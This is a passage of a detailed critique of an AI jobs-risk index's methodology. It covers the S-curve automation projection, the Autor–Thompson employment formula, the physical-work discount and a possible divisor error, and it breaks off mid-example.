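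## How automation is projected forward, and where the range comes from

The scores for present automation describe how people used chatbots in 2024 and 2025. To project them forward, Digital Planet moves every task along the same S-shaped curve. The result depends on two numbers, which the researchers chose by judgement, citing no evidence for either in the methodology. The *automation factor* is the 25% they assign to the activity with the heaviest chatbot use relative to its share of work. The *time progression* is how far every task moves along the curve, which they set at 5.

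### The formula

An S-shaped, or logistic, curve is a common way to describe how a technology spreads. Growth is slow at first, fastest at the midpoint and slow again near 100%. Digital Planet's projection amounts to one line:

New score = logistic(logit(old score) + 5)

The two functions undo each other. The *logit* converts a percentage into a position along the horizontal axis of the curve, and the *logistic* function converts a position back into a percentage. For a share p and a position x:

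logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The expression p ÷ (1 − p) gives the odds. If AI does 1% of a task, the odds are 1 to 99, and their natural logarithm is about −4.6. Adding 5 gives 0.4, and the logistic function turns 0.4 into 60%. So a task that is 1% automated today becomes 60% automated.

Adding 5 to the logarithm multiplies the odds by about 148. A very small score therefore grows almost 150-fold, but larger scores grow by a smaller factor because they can't exceed 100%. A score of 10% becomes 94%. In the invented example from the previous section, activity A rises from 25% to 98%, B from 2.5% to about 79%, and C from 0.06% to about 8%.

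The projection keeps the activities in the same order but changes the gaps between them. A's score starts at ten times B's and ends only a quarter higher than B's. Differences among heavily automated tasks nearly disappear, and the projection is most sensitive to starting scores between roughly 0.1% and a few per cent. A task that starts at 0.2% ends at 23%, and one that starts at 0.4% ends at 37%. The chatbot records are too rough to distinguish two such tasks with any confidence.

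In the model, an activity with a score of zero stays at zero however far AI advances, because multiplying odds of zero by 148 gives zero. This affects only activities for which neither the Claude nor the Copilot records produce a positive score. A task missing from the Claude data can still get a score from other tasks in the same Intermediate Work Activity (IWA). Keeping unscored activities at zero is cautious, and probably too cautious for work that chatbots couldn't do in 2025 and agents can do now.

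### How much the two choices matter

The table applies three values of the time progression to the same starting scores. Only the middle column uses Digital Planet's baseline.

| Automated today | Progression of 3 | Progression of 5 | Progression of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 13% | 52% |
| 1% | 17% | 60% | 92% |
| 2.5% | 34% | 79% | 97% |
| 10% | 69% | 94% | 99% |
| 25% | 87% | 98% | 99.7% |

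A task at 1% changes only slightly with a value of 3 but becomes almost completely automated with 7, while a task at 25% ends up mostly automated with either value.

The automation factor has a similar effect, because it scales every starting score. If Digital Planet had assumed that the most affected tasks were 10% automated instead of 25%, a task now at 1% would start at 0.4% and end at about 37% instead of 60%. For most tasks, this has almost the same effect as lowering the time progression from 5 to about 4.1, so someone who thinks 25% is too high but expects faster adoption could arrive at nearly the same projection.

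### Where 2.7 million and 19.5 million come from

Digital Planet attributes the range of 2.7 to 19.5 million jobs to slower and faster adoption curves, and calls its baseline "an intermediate choice of distance parameter". This suggests that the researchers changed only the time progression. But the report, methodology and appendix don't give the values they used, so a reader of those documents can't reproduce either end of the range or judge how slow the slower curve is. These values matter a great deal for some workers, because the Fletcher School counts 33 "tipping point" occupations whose projected losses go from under 10% to over 40% depending on the speed of adoption.

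The range differs from a confidence interval, which expresses how far an estimate might be off because researchers observed only a sample. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes confidence intervals for its *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR had few very long tasks to test with, so adding more would narrow it.

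The researchers chose the inputs that set the ends of Digital Planet's range, so collecting more chatbot conversations would not narrow it in the same way. If they varied only the speed of adoption, the real uncertainty is wider than the published range, because the range leaves out doubts about the 25% assumption, the labelling of conversations and the formula that converts lost tasks into lost jobs.

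In May, Fortune (2026) mixed up two scenarios, pairing the 9.3 million jobs from the median scenario with the $200 billion in lost income from the slow one. The median scenario's lost income is $757 billion. Fortune's pairing would imply a loss of about $21,500 a year per lost job, far below what programmers or analysts earn.

### From units to years

The methodology gives "no pre-defined conversion rate" between units of progression and real years, but covering five units within the report's two-to-five-year horizon implies a speed of 1 to 2.5 units a year.

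Other measures of AI's spread and ability are also percentages, so their rates of change can be expressed in the same units. These conversions are rough, and none of the measures is the share of a task that AI does, but they provide a comparison for the horizon.

Business adoption has moved at about half a unit a year. The Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms every two weeks whether they used AI recently. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026. The Bureau previously asked a narrower question, about AI in producing goods and services. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the share answering yes to that question grew from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, also roughly half a unit a year. A logistic curve rises at a steady rate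 in these units, so the Census figures lend some support to the shape Digital Planet chose, though not the pace.

The number of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work they hand over to it, however. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Estimates of adoption also depend on who is asked and how. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for an AI product at more than half by September 2026, apparently using records from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical. Because so many firms use AI only lightly, automation within them could increase much faster than the number of firms using AI.

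The best evidence on ordinary office work comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). Experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based O*NET tasks, and a result counted as a success if the grader thought a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, or about 0.35 units a year.

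Agents have advanced faster on software and research tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

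In Mertens and colleagues' data, task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is compatible with the slower-sounding rise from 60% to 70% because success on office tasks falls only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in success means much longer tasks can be done at the same success rate. When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed earlier METR data, success fell about four times as steeply with length. If that slope still holds, a doubling every 3.6 months amounts to about 1.1 units a year.

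| Measure | Units a year | Years to cover five units |
|---|---|---|
| Pace implied by the index's horizon | 1 to 2.5 | 2 to 5 |
| US businesses using AI | 0.5 | 10 |
| AI success on text-based office tasks | 0.35 | 14 |
| AI success on METR's tasks | 1.1 | 4.6 |

Only the METR figure falls within the horizon, near its slow end. The projection could still be right, because use can grow faster than ability. If AI can already do most of a task but people seldom use it for that, use could jump without a better model. But for the baseline to hold, automation must deepen much faster than business adoption has spread so far, which seems more likely in programming than in the economy as a whole.

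Even in software, AI agents may perform better on tests than in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By late 2026, agents have improved enough to fit Digital Planet's faster scenario, but the adoption figures look more like the slower one.

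### One curve for every task

Digital Planet assumes that all tasks lie on the same curve and move the same distance along it. Some evidence supports this for text-based work. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models raised success on short and long tasks by about the same amount in logit units, with broadly similar gains in most job families. This is very close to adding a fixed number to every task's logit. But they tested only tasks on which a language model could reduce the time needed by at least 10%, so the result doesn't extend to the many other tasks that the index moves by the same five units.

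The METR update also points to a difference between work that a computer can check and work that calls for judgement. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but this is much harder when success is poorly defined or slow to appear. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this difference lasts, AI should improve faster at debugging than at choosing a research direction.

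A low score can also have several causes, but the curve places every low score at an early stage of growth. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) lists reasons why people may not use AI for a task that it could in theory speed up, including the limits of current models, legal constraints and the need for particular software. Suppose two tasks both score 1%, one because companies only recently began to try AI on it and the other because the law requires a licensed person to do it. The formula raises both to 60%. The first might well reach that level, but the second will probably stay near 1% until the law changes.

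### Cost and the missing ceiling

The curve also has no ceiling below 100%, so any task with a positive score becomes almost fully automated with enough progression. The most affected tasks reach 98% in the baseline. By comparison, Mertens and colleagues project that AI will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a minimally sufficient quality. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. Success in their test is also easier than automation at work, since they gave the models all the information each task required. Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that people should not read the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

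Cost is the main argument for a ceiling. Neil Thompson directs the FutureTech research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-wrote both the *Crashing Waves* study and the employment formula that Digital Planet uses. In *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026), he and Damian Saccocio argue that firms will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, not simply when it can do the work.

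His group's earlier study of computer vision covered about 1,000 tasks in roughly 800 occupations. At the prices firms then faced, automating made financial sense for 23% of the wages involved. A vision system costs about as much to build whether it saves one person an hour a day or does the work of a hundred people. A system that spots spoiled ingredients might therefore pay off for a factory that bakes 70 million loaves a year, but it would never pay off for a corner bakery.

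Thompson accepts that language models lower this barrier, because a firm can rent a general-purpose model instead of building its own. The remaining cost is checking the output. If it is usable about two-thirds of the time, someone has to find and fix the other third, and making a usually correct system reliable is often the most expensive step. *Crashing Waves* found that the best models reached 60% success on tasks of about an hour and a half by mid-2024, but through the third quarter of 2025 they reached 80% only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

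Larger firms use AI more, which fits the cost argument. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) cites Census figures showing that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49. Thompson also told Ben Lorica in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (2026) that the fixed costs of deploying AI favour larger firms. Larger firms may be ahead for other reasons too, such as having more kinds of work to try it on.

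For some tasks, automating only part of the work may be cheapest. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research in which full automation can be too expensive even when technically feasible, especially for complex tasks with many subtasks. Spreading the development cost across more users raises the level of automation worth paying for, so this kind of ceiling would rise as AI becomes cheaper and more reliable.

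Adding a ceiling to Digital Planet's formula is simple. For a ceiling c, the new score is:

New score = c × logistic(logit(old score ÷ c) + 5)

With the ceiling c at 50%, a task that starts at 25% ends at about 50% instead of 98%, and one that starts at 1% ends at 38% instead of 60%. The ceiling makes little difference to a task that starts at 0.1%, which ends at 11% instead of 13%. A ceiling would therefore cut the projections most for tasks that people already give to chatbots, and so for the writers and programmers near the top of the ranking. Nobody knows the right ceiling for each task, and setting them all would add hundreds of judgements to the model. Leaving them out is also a judgement, and it raises the projected losses.

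### A slow start

Digital Planet warns of a slow start, which it calls a *J-curve*, while firms replace old systems and retrain staff. The model leaves out this delay. It calculates only a starting point and an end point for each task, and treats the jobs as lost once the tasks are automated. A J-curve would postpone the losses without changing their total, which makes the two-year end of the horizon less plausible than the five-year end.

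The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues described something that looks like a J-curve. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, but on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. They may be right that the gains are coming, or too hopeful about a technology they have just bought. A few early years with little effect on employment would fit both the J-curve and Digital Planet's slower scenario, so it is hard to distinguish a delayed loss from a small one using early employment figures.

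## How lost tasks become lost jobs

An occupation that loses 40% of its work could lose fewer than 40% of its jobs if cheaper output attracts more customers, or more than 40% if the remaining work is too hard for many of the people who used to do the job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) fitted a formula to four decades of change in American occupations. Digital Planet uses that formula to estimate how many jobs an occupation loses when AI takes over some of its work.

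### The two clerks

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers would soon take over. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks compiled stock lists and worked out prices. Anyone who simply counted the tasks a computer could do would have predicted similar futures for both.

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
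|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the kind of work that computers left for people. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, the easier part of an accounting clerk's job, and left the problems that someone has to understand and resolve. Scanners and stock systems took over the harder part of an inventory clerk's job and left counting, weighing and shelving.

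Their theory makes two main assumptions. Workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and everyone in an occupation must do every task that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation. The same task can be hard for one occupation and easy for another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant, so software that proofreads can help the professor and threaten the assistant.

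Automation affects employment in two ways. Removing tasks reduces demand for labour in an occupation, which tends to lower both employment and pay. Automation also changes the average expertise of the remaining tasks, and so the supply of people who can do the job. If the remaining tasks require more expertise, fewer people qualify, so employment falls and pay rises; if they require less, the opposite happens.

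Another possible explanation for the decline of accounting clerks is that each clerk became so productive that firms needed fewer of them. Autor and Thompson accept that this is plausible, but they exclude it from their model by assuming that when an occupation's output gets cheaper, customers buy so much more that total spending on it rises. That may be true for some of the work AI does, but nobody knows whether people would buy that much more advertising copy or market research.

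### The test on 303 occupations

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson identified the tasks each occupation had gained and lost by comparing the government's 1977 job descriptions with O*NET's from 2018. The two sources word the same task differently, so the researchers used a *text embedding*, which turns sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when the sentences have similar meanings. They counted 1977 tasks with no close match in 2018 as removed, and 2018 tasks with no close match in 1977 as added. File clerks, for example, lost 13% of their 1977 tasks, including entering data on tabulating cards with a keypunch, and 5% of their 2018 tasks were new, including entering file data into computer systems.

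The researchers measured expertise by the words in each task description. Descriptions of specialist work tend to use uncommon words from a particular field, so descriptions with many such words score high. A dispatcher's task of rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits scores 5.79, while a proofreader's task of placing proof and copy side by side on a reading board scores −6.24. The measure has some odd results. For example, Autor and Thompson note in the journal version of *Expertise* that executives' tasks score low when the descriptions are vague, as in "improve efficiency". Even so, differences in expertise accounted for about a third of the variation in pay between occupations in 1980 and about half in 2018.

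They then ran a regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with several factors at once, on 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018:

Change in log employment = constant + a × change in expertise + b × change in task quantity + group effect + error

All changes are per decade. The group effect makes the regression compare each occupation with others in the same broad group, such as clerical work or transport. Without it, the general growth of professional jobs, for instance, could look like an effect of their tasks.

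The results fit the theory. Employment grew more slowly in occupations that came to require more expertise, and faster in those that gained tasks. Pay rose by about 18% for each standard deviation of added expertise and by about 3% for a 10% increase in tasks. Digital Planet uses only the employment results, so its index holds pay constant for workers who keep their jobs.

### The formula in the index

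Digital Planet doesn't give the coefficients it uses, but it describes the regression they come from. This version leaves out four outlying occupations and combines added and removed tasks into one net change. Only one set of results in *Expertise* fits the full description:

Change in log employment = −0.589 × change in expertise + 1.296 × change in task quantity

Expertise is measured in standard deviations, and the change in task quantity as a fraction of the original amount, so a 40% loss of tasks enters as −0.4. The standard errors, which measure statistical uncertainty, are 0.184 for expertise and 0.485 for task quantity.

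For each occupation, the calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply the yearly frequency of each task by the share that AI doesn't do, and add up the results. Comparing this total with the original gives the loss in task quantity.
2. Work out the average expertise of the tasks before and after automation, and divide the difference by the standard deviation across occupations.
3. Put both changes into the formula to get the change in log employment.
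4. Raise *e* (about 2.718) to that power. The result is the share of jobs that remain, and the rest is the job loss.

The second step needs an expertise score for every task. Digital Planet bases these scores on O*NET's Job Zones, which grade how much preparation an occupation requires, rather than on word rarity. A Job Zone applies to a whole occupation, so at first a lawyer's filing documents and arguing in court have the same grade. Digital Planet converts each task description into 384 numbers with a text-embedding model and fits a regression that predicts the Job Zone from those numbers. The prediction is the task's expertise score. Filing documents should then score lower than arguing in court, because its description resembles those of tasks that clerks do.

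The invented activity B from the earlier example shows how the formula works. The projection along the S-shaped curve raised its automation from 2.5% to about 79%. Suppose an occupation has two tasks that workers perform equally often, one in activity B and one that AI doesn't automate at all. It then loses 39.6% of its task quantity. If both tasks need the same expertise, log employment changes by 1.296 × −0.396 = −0.513. Since *e* to the power of −0.513 is 0.60, the occupation loses 40% of its jobs.

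Now suppose the untouched task is about 0.6 standard deviations harder than the automated one. Workers spend more of their effort on the harder task, so average expertise rises by 0.2 and job loss grows to 47%. If the untouched task is easier by the same amount, average expertise falls by 0.2 and job loss is 33%. In this example, expertise affects job loss, but much less than the loss of tasks does.

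With expertise unchanged, the formula gives these losses:

| Tasks lost | Jobs lost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 25% | 28% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 62% |
| 100% | 73% |

An occupation loses a larger share of its jobs than of its tasks until task losses reach about 42%, and a smaller share after that. The last row makes no sense as a prediction, since an occupation with no work left would still keep 27% of its jobs. For writers and authors to reach their projected job loss of 57%, one of the highest, they would have to lose about 65% of their task quantity if their average expertise stayed the same.

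### The 0.75 rule

Digital Planet summarises the relationship by saying that each additional percentage point of automation leads to a job loss of 0.75 percentage points. It doesn't explain where the 0.75 comes from.

With expertise unchanged, the rate in the formula falls as an occupation loses more tasks. The first percentage point of lost tasks reduces employment by about 1.3 points. The rate falls to 0.75 when an occupation has lost about 42% of its tasks, and to 0.54 at 67%. The Fletcher School says AI will automate 67% of historians' tasks, the highest share of any occupation. The 0.75 figure is probably an average across occupations, perhaps after the discount for physical work.

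The rule therefore summarizes the model's output and is not separate evidence of how employers respond to automation. It is also unreliable for single occupations. For an occupation that loses 65% of its tasks, the rule gives a job loss of 49% (65% × 0.75), whereas the formula gives 57%.

### How well the formula carries over to AI

Autor and Thompson estimated their coefficients from much smaller changes than the index projects. In their charts, task quantity rises or falls by up to about 8% a decade, or roughly 30% over the whole period. The charts show averages for groups of occupations, so some occupations changed more. But a 65% loss within a few years is well outside the range for which they had much data.

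Formulas that give similar results for small changes can give very different results for large ones. Suppose employment were proportional to the remaining task quantity raised to the power of 1.296. An occupation that lost 10% of its tasks would lose 13% of its jobs, almost the same as in the index. One that lost 65% of its tasks would lose 74% of its jobs, compared with 57% in the index. Under this alternative, an occupation with no tasks sensibly has no jobs. This suggests that the index's formula understates losses where automation is nearly complete.

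The shorter timescale probably has the opposite effect, leading the formula to overstate job losses over two to five years. The regression measures both tasks and employment per decade, so its coefficients don't depend on the length of the period. The index therefore gives the same job loss whether the tasks disappear over four years or forty. But the occupations in the historical data had decades to shrink as people retired and younger workers chose other careers. Employers would have to cut jobs much faster to reach the same loss in two to five years.

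#### Relative and absolute losses

The regression compares occupations, so it is a poor guide to total employment. If AI removed 10% of the tasks in every occupation, no occupation would have lost more than any other, and any change in overall employment would appear in the regression's constant. The historical coefficient of 1.296 measures how much employment in an occupation that lost more tasks fell behind employment in similar occupations. Some of the workers it lost may have moved to those other occupations.

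Digital Planet says its prediction combines only the two changes, without a constant or group effects. It treats the result as an absolute loss and adds the losses across occupations. If many displaced workers find other jobs, the total overstates the fall in employment. An economy-wide drop in demand for labour would tend to make the total understate that fall, but the regression can't detect such a drop.

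Using a coefficient from comparisons within groups lowers the projections. When Autor and Thompson related employment to task quantity alone, with no group effects, the coefficient was 3.57, which would raise the job loss in the two-task example from 40% to 76%. The larger coefficient would be a worse guide, though, because broad groups such as factory work and the professions grew at different rates for many reasons besides their tasks, including foreign trade.

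#### The choice of regression

Digital Planet chose this version because it was the only one in which both coefficients had a p-value of 0.01 or less. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real relationship. This is a weak reason for choosing a model. In the version with all 303 occupations, the coefficient on expertise has a p-value of about 0.011, just above the threshold.

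The four missing occupations are telephone operators, a group of office machine operators, a group of textile machine operators, and lathe, milling and turning machine operatives. Employment in all four collapsed, which Autor and Thompson attribute to automation and international trade. They left these occupations out as an exploratory step, partly because their model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do. That is a reasonable way to test the model, but occupations that nearly disappeared are among the most relevant cases for an index of how far AI could shrink occupations.

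Another version of the regression separates removed tasks from added ones. It seems a better match for the index, which only removes tasks. Both alternatives give somewhat higher losses in the two-task example:

| Version of the regression | Job loss, expertise unchanged | Job loss, expertise up by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the index: four occupations left out | 40% | 47% |
| All 303 occupations | 43% | 49% |
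| Removed tasks only, four occupations left out | 43% | 51% |

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the index's coefficient. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of task quantity runs from about 0.35 to 2.25. In the example with unchanged expertise, that interval implies a job loss of 13% to 59%. The published range of 2.7 to 19.5 million jobs doesn't appear to include this uncertainty.

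#### Different measures of expertise and tasks

The index takes its coefficient on expertise from a measure based on rare words but applies it to a measure based on preparation for the job. The two measures can rank occupations differently. By word rarity, construction workers and mechanics in 1980 averaged 0.69 standard deviations above the mean, while the group that contains most professionals averaged only 0.09. A measure based on Job Zones would almost certainly put the professionals well ahead. The mismatch could raise or lower the projected loss, depending on the occupation, though expertise usually affects it less than task quantity does.

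Autor and Thompson also measure task quantity differently from the index. They counted the tasks in a job description and treated a task as removed only if nothing similar remained in 2018. File clerks still kept records of borrowed files in 2018, with computers to help them, so that task counted as fully retained. The index would treat a task that is 79% automated as 79% gone. If the historical job losses partly reflect tasks that computers sped up without removing, then the coefficient of 1.296 already includes some of that effect, and the index counts it twice. But errors in matching old and new task descriptions would tend to make the coefficient too small, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

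Weighting tasks by frequency alone can also distort an occupation's estimated losses. An analyst might answer emails every hour and write a long report twice a month. By Digital Planet's yearly counts, the emails make up 2,080 of the analyst's 2,104 tasks, or 99%. Automating them would count as removing nearly the whole job, even if the reports took up most of the analyst's time.

#### Evidence of cause

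An occupation may lose tasks because it is already in decline, so a correlation between lost tasks and lost jobs doesn't prove that one caused the other. Autor and Thompson tried to isolate the effect of computers by looking at routine tasks, which made up about half of all tasks in 1977 and two-thirds of those that later disappeared. For each occupation, they calculated how much task quantity and average expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. They then checked whether these two numbers predicted later employment.

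The predicted rise in expertise was associated with falling employment, but only after they excluded the four outliers. The predicted loss of tasks had no significant relationship with employment in either sample. They concluded that rising expertise requirements reduced employment in routine jobs more than falling task quantities did. This is awkward for the index, because most of the job loss in its formula comes from task quantity.

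The test was too weak to detect an effect of the expected size, so its result doesn't refute the formula. It was weak because an occupation's share of routine tasks poorly predicted how many tasks it would lose. An extra 10 percentage points of routine tasks in 1977 went with an extra net loss of only about 0.4% of tasks by 2018. Even so, the result leaves the index's most important coefficient based on a correlation, and if shrinking occupations tend to lose tasks, that coefficient is too high.

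### New tasks and new jobs

The index leaves out new tasks in existing occupations. In the historical regression, the change in task quantity is the share of tasks added minus the share removed, but Digital Planet counts only the share removed. If the occupation in the two-task example gained new work equal to 10% of its original task quantity, such as checking what AI produces, its job loss would fall from 40% to 32%.

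The index also leaves out new jobs elsewhere in the economy, including in occupations that don't exist yet. Digital Planet says it excluded them because there is little evidence on how many jobs AI will create. It notes that the World Economic Forum's projections of new jobs rely largely on employer surveys and expectations rather than observed results. It plans to include job creation when the evidence improves.

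The evidence on new jobs is thin, but the index applies a stricter standard to gains than to losses, since its projected losses are also estimates about the future. Leaving out job creation has the same effect on the total as assuming there will be none.

The 9.3 million is therefore closer to a gross figure than a net one. It leaves out jobs that appear in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 9.3 million fewer Americans would be in work. It does allow for some recovery within each occupation, because Autor and Thompson fitted the formula to historical changes in employment. Those changes include any jobs saved because automation made an occupation's output cheaper and demand for it rose.

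Digital Planet sometimes claims more than this supports. In the first of its main takeaways, it urges readers to reject the argument that AI will simply help people move to higher-value work, as earlier technologies did. It may be right, but its calculation can't test that argument because it includes no new work.

### What Autor and Thompson expect from AI

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Autor and Thompson apply their theory to AI without estimating how many jobs it will eliminate. They think it is more useful to ask which of a job's tasks AI will take over, and whether those are the hard or the easy ones.

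Autor and Thompson use programmers as an example. For senior engineers, AI takes over the easier work, such as standard code and routine debugging, which leaves more time for design and difficult problems. Their pay will probably rise. For junior engineers, writing working code is the expert part of the job, so AI is likely to lower starting pay. It could also increase employment, because people who know what they want to build could enter the field without deep technical skills. They argue that forecasters miss this split when they treat programmers as a single group.

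The index uses their formula to make such a prediction, a 55% job loss for computer programmers. That corresponds to losing about 62% of tasks with expertise unchanged. The formula allows falling expertise to create jobs, but to keep employment steady after losing that many tasks, the average expertise of the job would have to fall by about 1.4 standard deviations. The changes in their historical charts reach only about 0.3 standard deviations per decade.

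In medicine, the American AI Jobs Risk Index predicts that AI able to diagnose complex conditions will weaken doctors' hold on that work and perhaps lower their pay. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants could do more of it and earn more, if the rules allowed them to. Patients in rural areas, where specialists are scarce, could get better care.

Autor and Thompson also emphasise new work. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that didn't exist in 1940. They reject the idea that there is only a limited amount of new expertise for people to learn, which they call the "lump of expertise fallacy". But they warn that new work usually benefits people other than those who lost the old work, and may not arrive fast enough to make up for the losses. They therefore favour wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.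 Workers eligible for an American scheme of this kind, for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade, returned to work about three months sooner than comparable workers and earned about $18,000 more over four years.

They are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, and less certain about 2040 and 2050. This is compatible with the index's headline, since losing 6% of jobs would leave most people's work in place. Their theory is harder to reconcile with the way the index uses it. They describe it as a framework for "marginal automation", in which machines take over some tasks and people keep the rest. In the index's median scenario, AI does 98% of the most affected tasks and roughly two-thirds of the work in the top-ranked occupations.

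## The discount for physical work and the count of jobs and wages

The employment formula gives each occupation a percentage of jobs lost. Digital Planet lowers this percentage for physical occupations before multiplying it by employment and pay, because the index would otherwise project implausibly high losses for some manual jobs. Bailiffs share an automation score with proofreaders, and many other physical tasks get their scores from people who use chatbots for desk work.

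### How the discount works

Digital Planet uses five O*NET ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 5, as signs of physical work. Four rate how important an activity is to the job: general physical activity such as climbing and lifting, handling objects, controlling machines, and operating vehicles or mechanised equipment. The fifth is time spent sitting, which Digital Planet reverses so that a high rating means little sitting.

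For each occupation, the index keeps only the highest of the five ratings and converts it into a *physicality coefficient*. The name is confusing, because a high coefficient means a less physical job. The coefficient then determines how much of the projected loss remains:

| Physicality coefficient | Multiplier | A projected loss of 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 to below 0.5 | 1/3 | 10% |
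| 0.5 to below 0.75 | 2/3 | 20% |
| 0.75 or above | 1 | 30% |

If O*NET has no ratings for an occupation, Digital Planet averages the coefficients of the occupations with the closest official codes.

The index also manually sets the projected loss for legislators to zero, because market forces don't determine how many there are. This is sensible, but the same reasoning would apply to judges, and the methodology makes no exception for them.

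The discount is a crude correction. Because it uses only the highest rating, one physical part of a job can reduce the losses projected from the rest. Digital Planet lists library assistants among the occupations in which handling objects is important, so shelving books may reduce the losses projected from their desk work. Standing is also a loose sign of physical work, since someone can stand at a counter while doing work that software could do, such as answering questions. The division into four groups also treats similar occupations very differently. An occupation with a coefficient of 0.50 keeps twice as much of its projected loss as one with a coefficient of 0.49, although the two are almost equally physical.

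The discount can also adjust for physical work that the formula has already accounted for. Suppose half of a job is moving stock, which people don't use chatbots for, and the other half is paperwork that AI takes over. If the stock-moving tasks already have low automation scores, the formula counts little more than the paperwork as lost. The discount then reduces that loss by a third or more, so the index probably understates losses in mixed jobs like this.

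### An inconsistency in the published method

Digital Planet says it calculates the coefficient by subtracting 1 from the highest rating, dividing by 5 and subtracting the result from 1. It says the division puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but ratings from 1 to 5 span only four points, so the most physical job possible would get a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 0. Dividing by 4 would produce the intended scale. O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* divides by 4 when it converts the same kind of rating, so a 3 becomes (3 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 50%.

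The difference can change an occupation's result. With a highest rating of 4.4:

- *Dividing by 5* gives 1 − 3.4 ÷ 5 = 0.32, so the multiplier is 1/3.
- *Dividing by 4* gives 1 − 3.4 ÷ 4 = 0.15, so the multiplier is 0.

If the formula projected a 30% loss for this occupation, the index would show 10% in the first case and nothing in the second. The choice of divisor affects three ranges of ratings:

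| Highest rating | Multiplier, dividing by 5 | Multiplier, dividing by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2, up to 2.25 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Above 3, up to 3.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 4, up to 4.75 | 1/3 | 0 |

Dividing by 4 never gives a higher multiplier than dividing by 5. So if Digital Planet divided by 5, its total of 9.3 million jobs is higher than it would be on the scale it meant to use.

The written method alone doesn't show whether Digital Planet divided by 4 or by 5. The Fletcher School says that 38% of American workers are "AI-proof", which would fit division by 4 better if the term means a projected loss of zero. If Digital Planet divided by 5, an occupation gets a multiplier of zero only if its highest average rating is above 4.75, which requires more than three-quarters of the people surveyed to choose the top rating. It seems unlikely that 38% of workers are in such occupations. But the School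 doesn't define "AI-proof", and its examples of roofers, orderlies and dishwashers all have projected losses below 1%, which are compatible with either divisor.

Anyone can test which divisor the index uses by comparing the job-loss figures in the dataset linked from Digital Planet's report with O*NET's ratings. A projected loss above zero for an occupation whose highest rating is between 4 and 4.75 would point to division by 5, while zeros throughout that range would point to division by 4.

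Whichever divisor it used, Digital Planet assumed that AI will eliminate none of an occupation's jobs when it set that occupation's multiplier to zero. The zero overrides any job loss projected from the usage records and the formula, so it can't be evidence that the work is safe from AI.

### From percentages to jobs and dollars

The remaining arithmetic is simple:

Jobs lost = adjusted percentage loss × employment

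Income lost = jobs lost × median wage

In the invented two-task occupation from the previous section, AI took over 39.6% of the work and the formula projected a job loss of 40.1%. Suppose the occupation has 50,000 workers, a median wage of $70,000 and a highest physical rating of 2.8. That rating gives a multiplier of 2/3 with either divisor.

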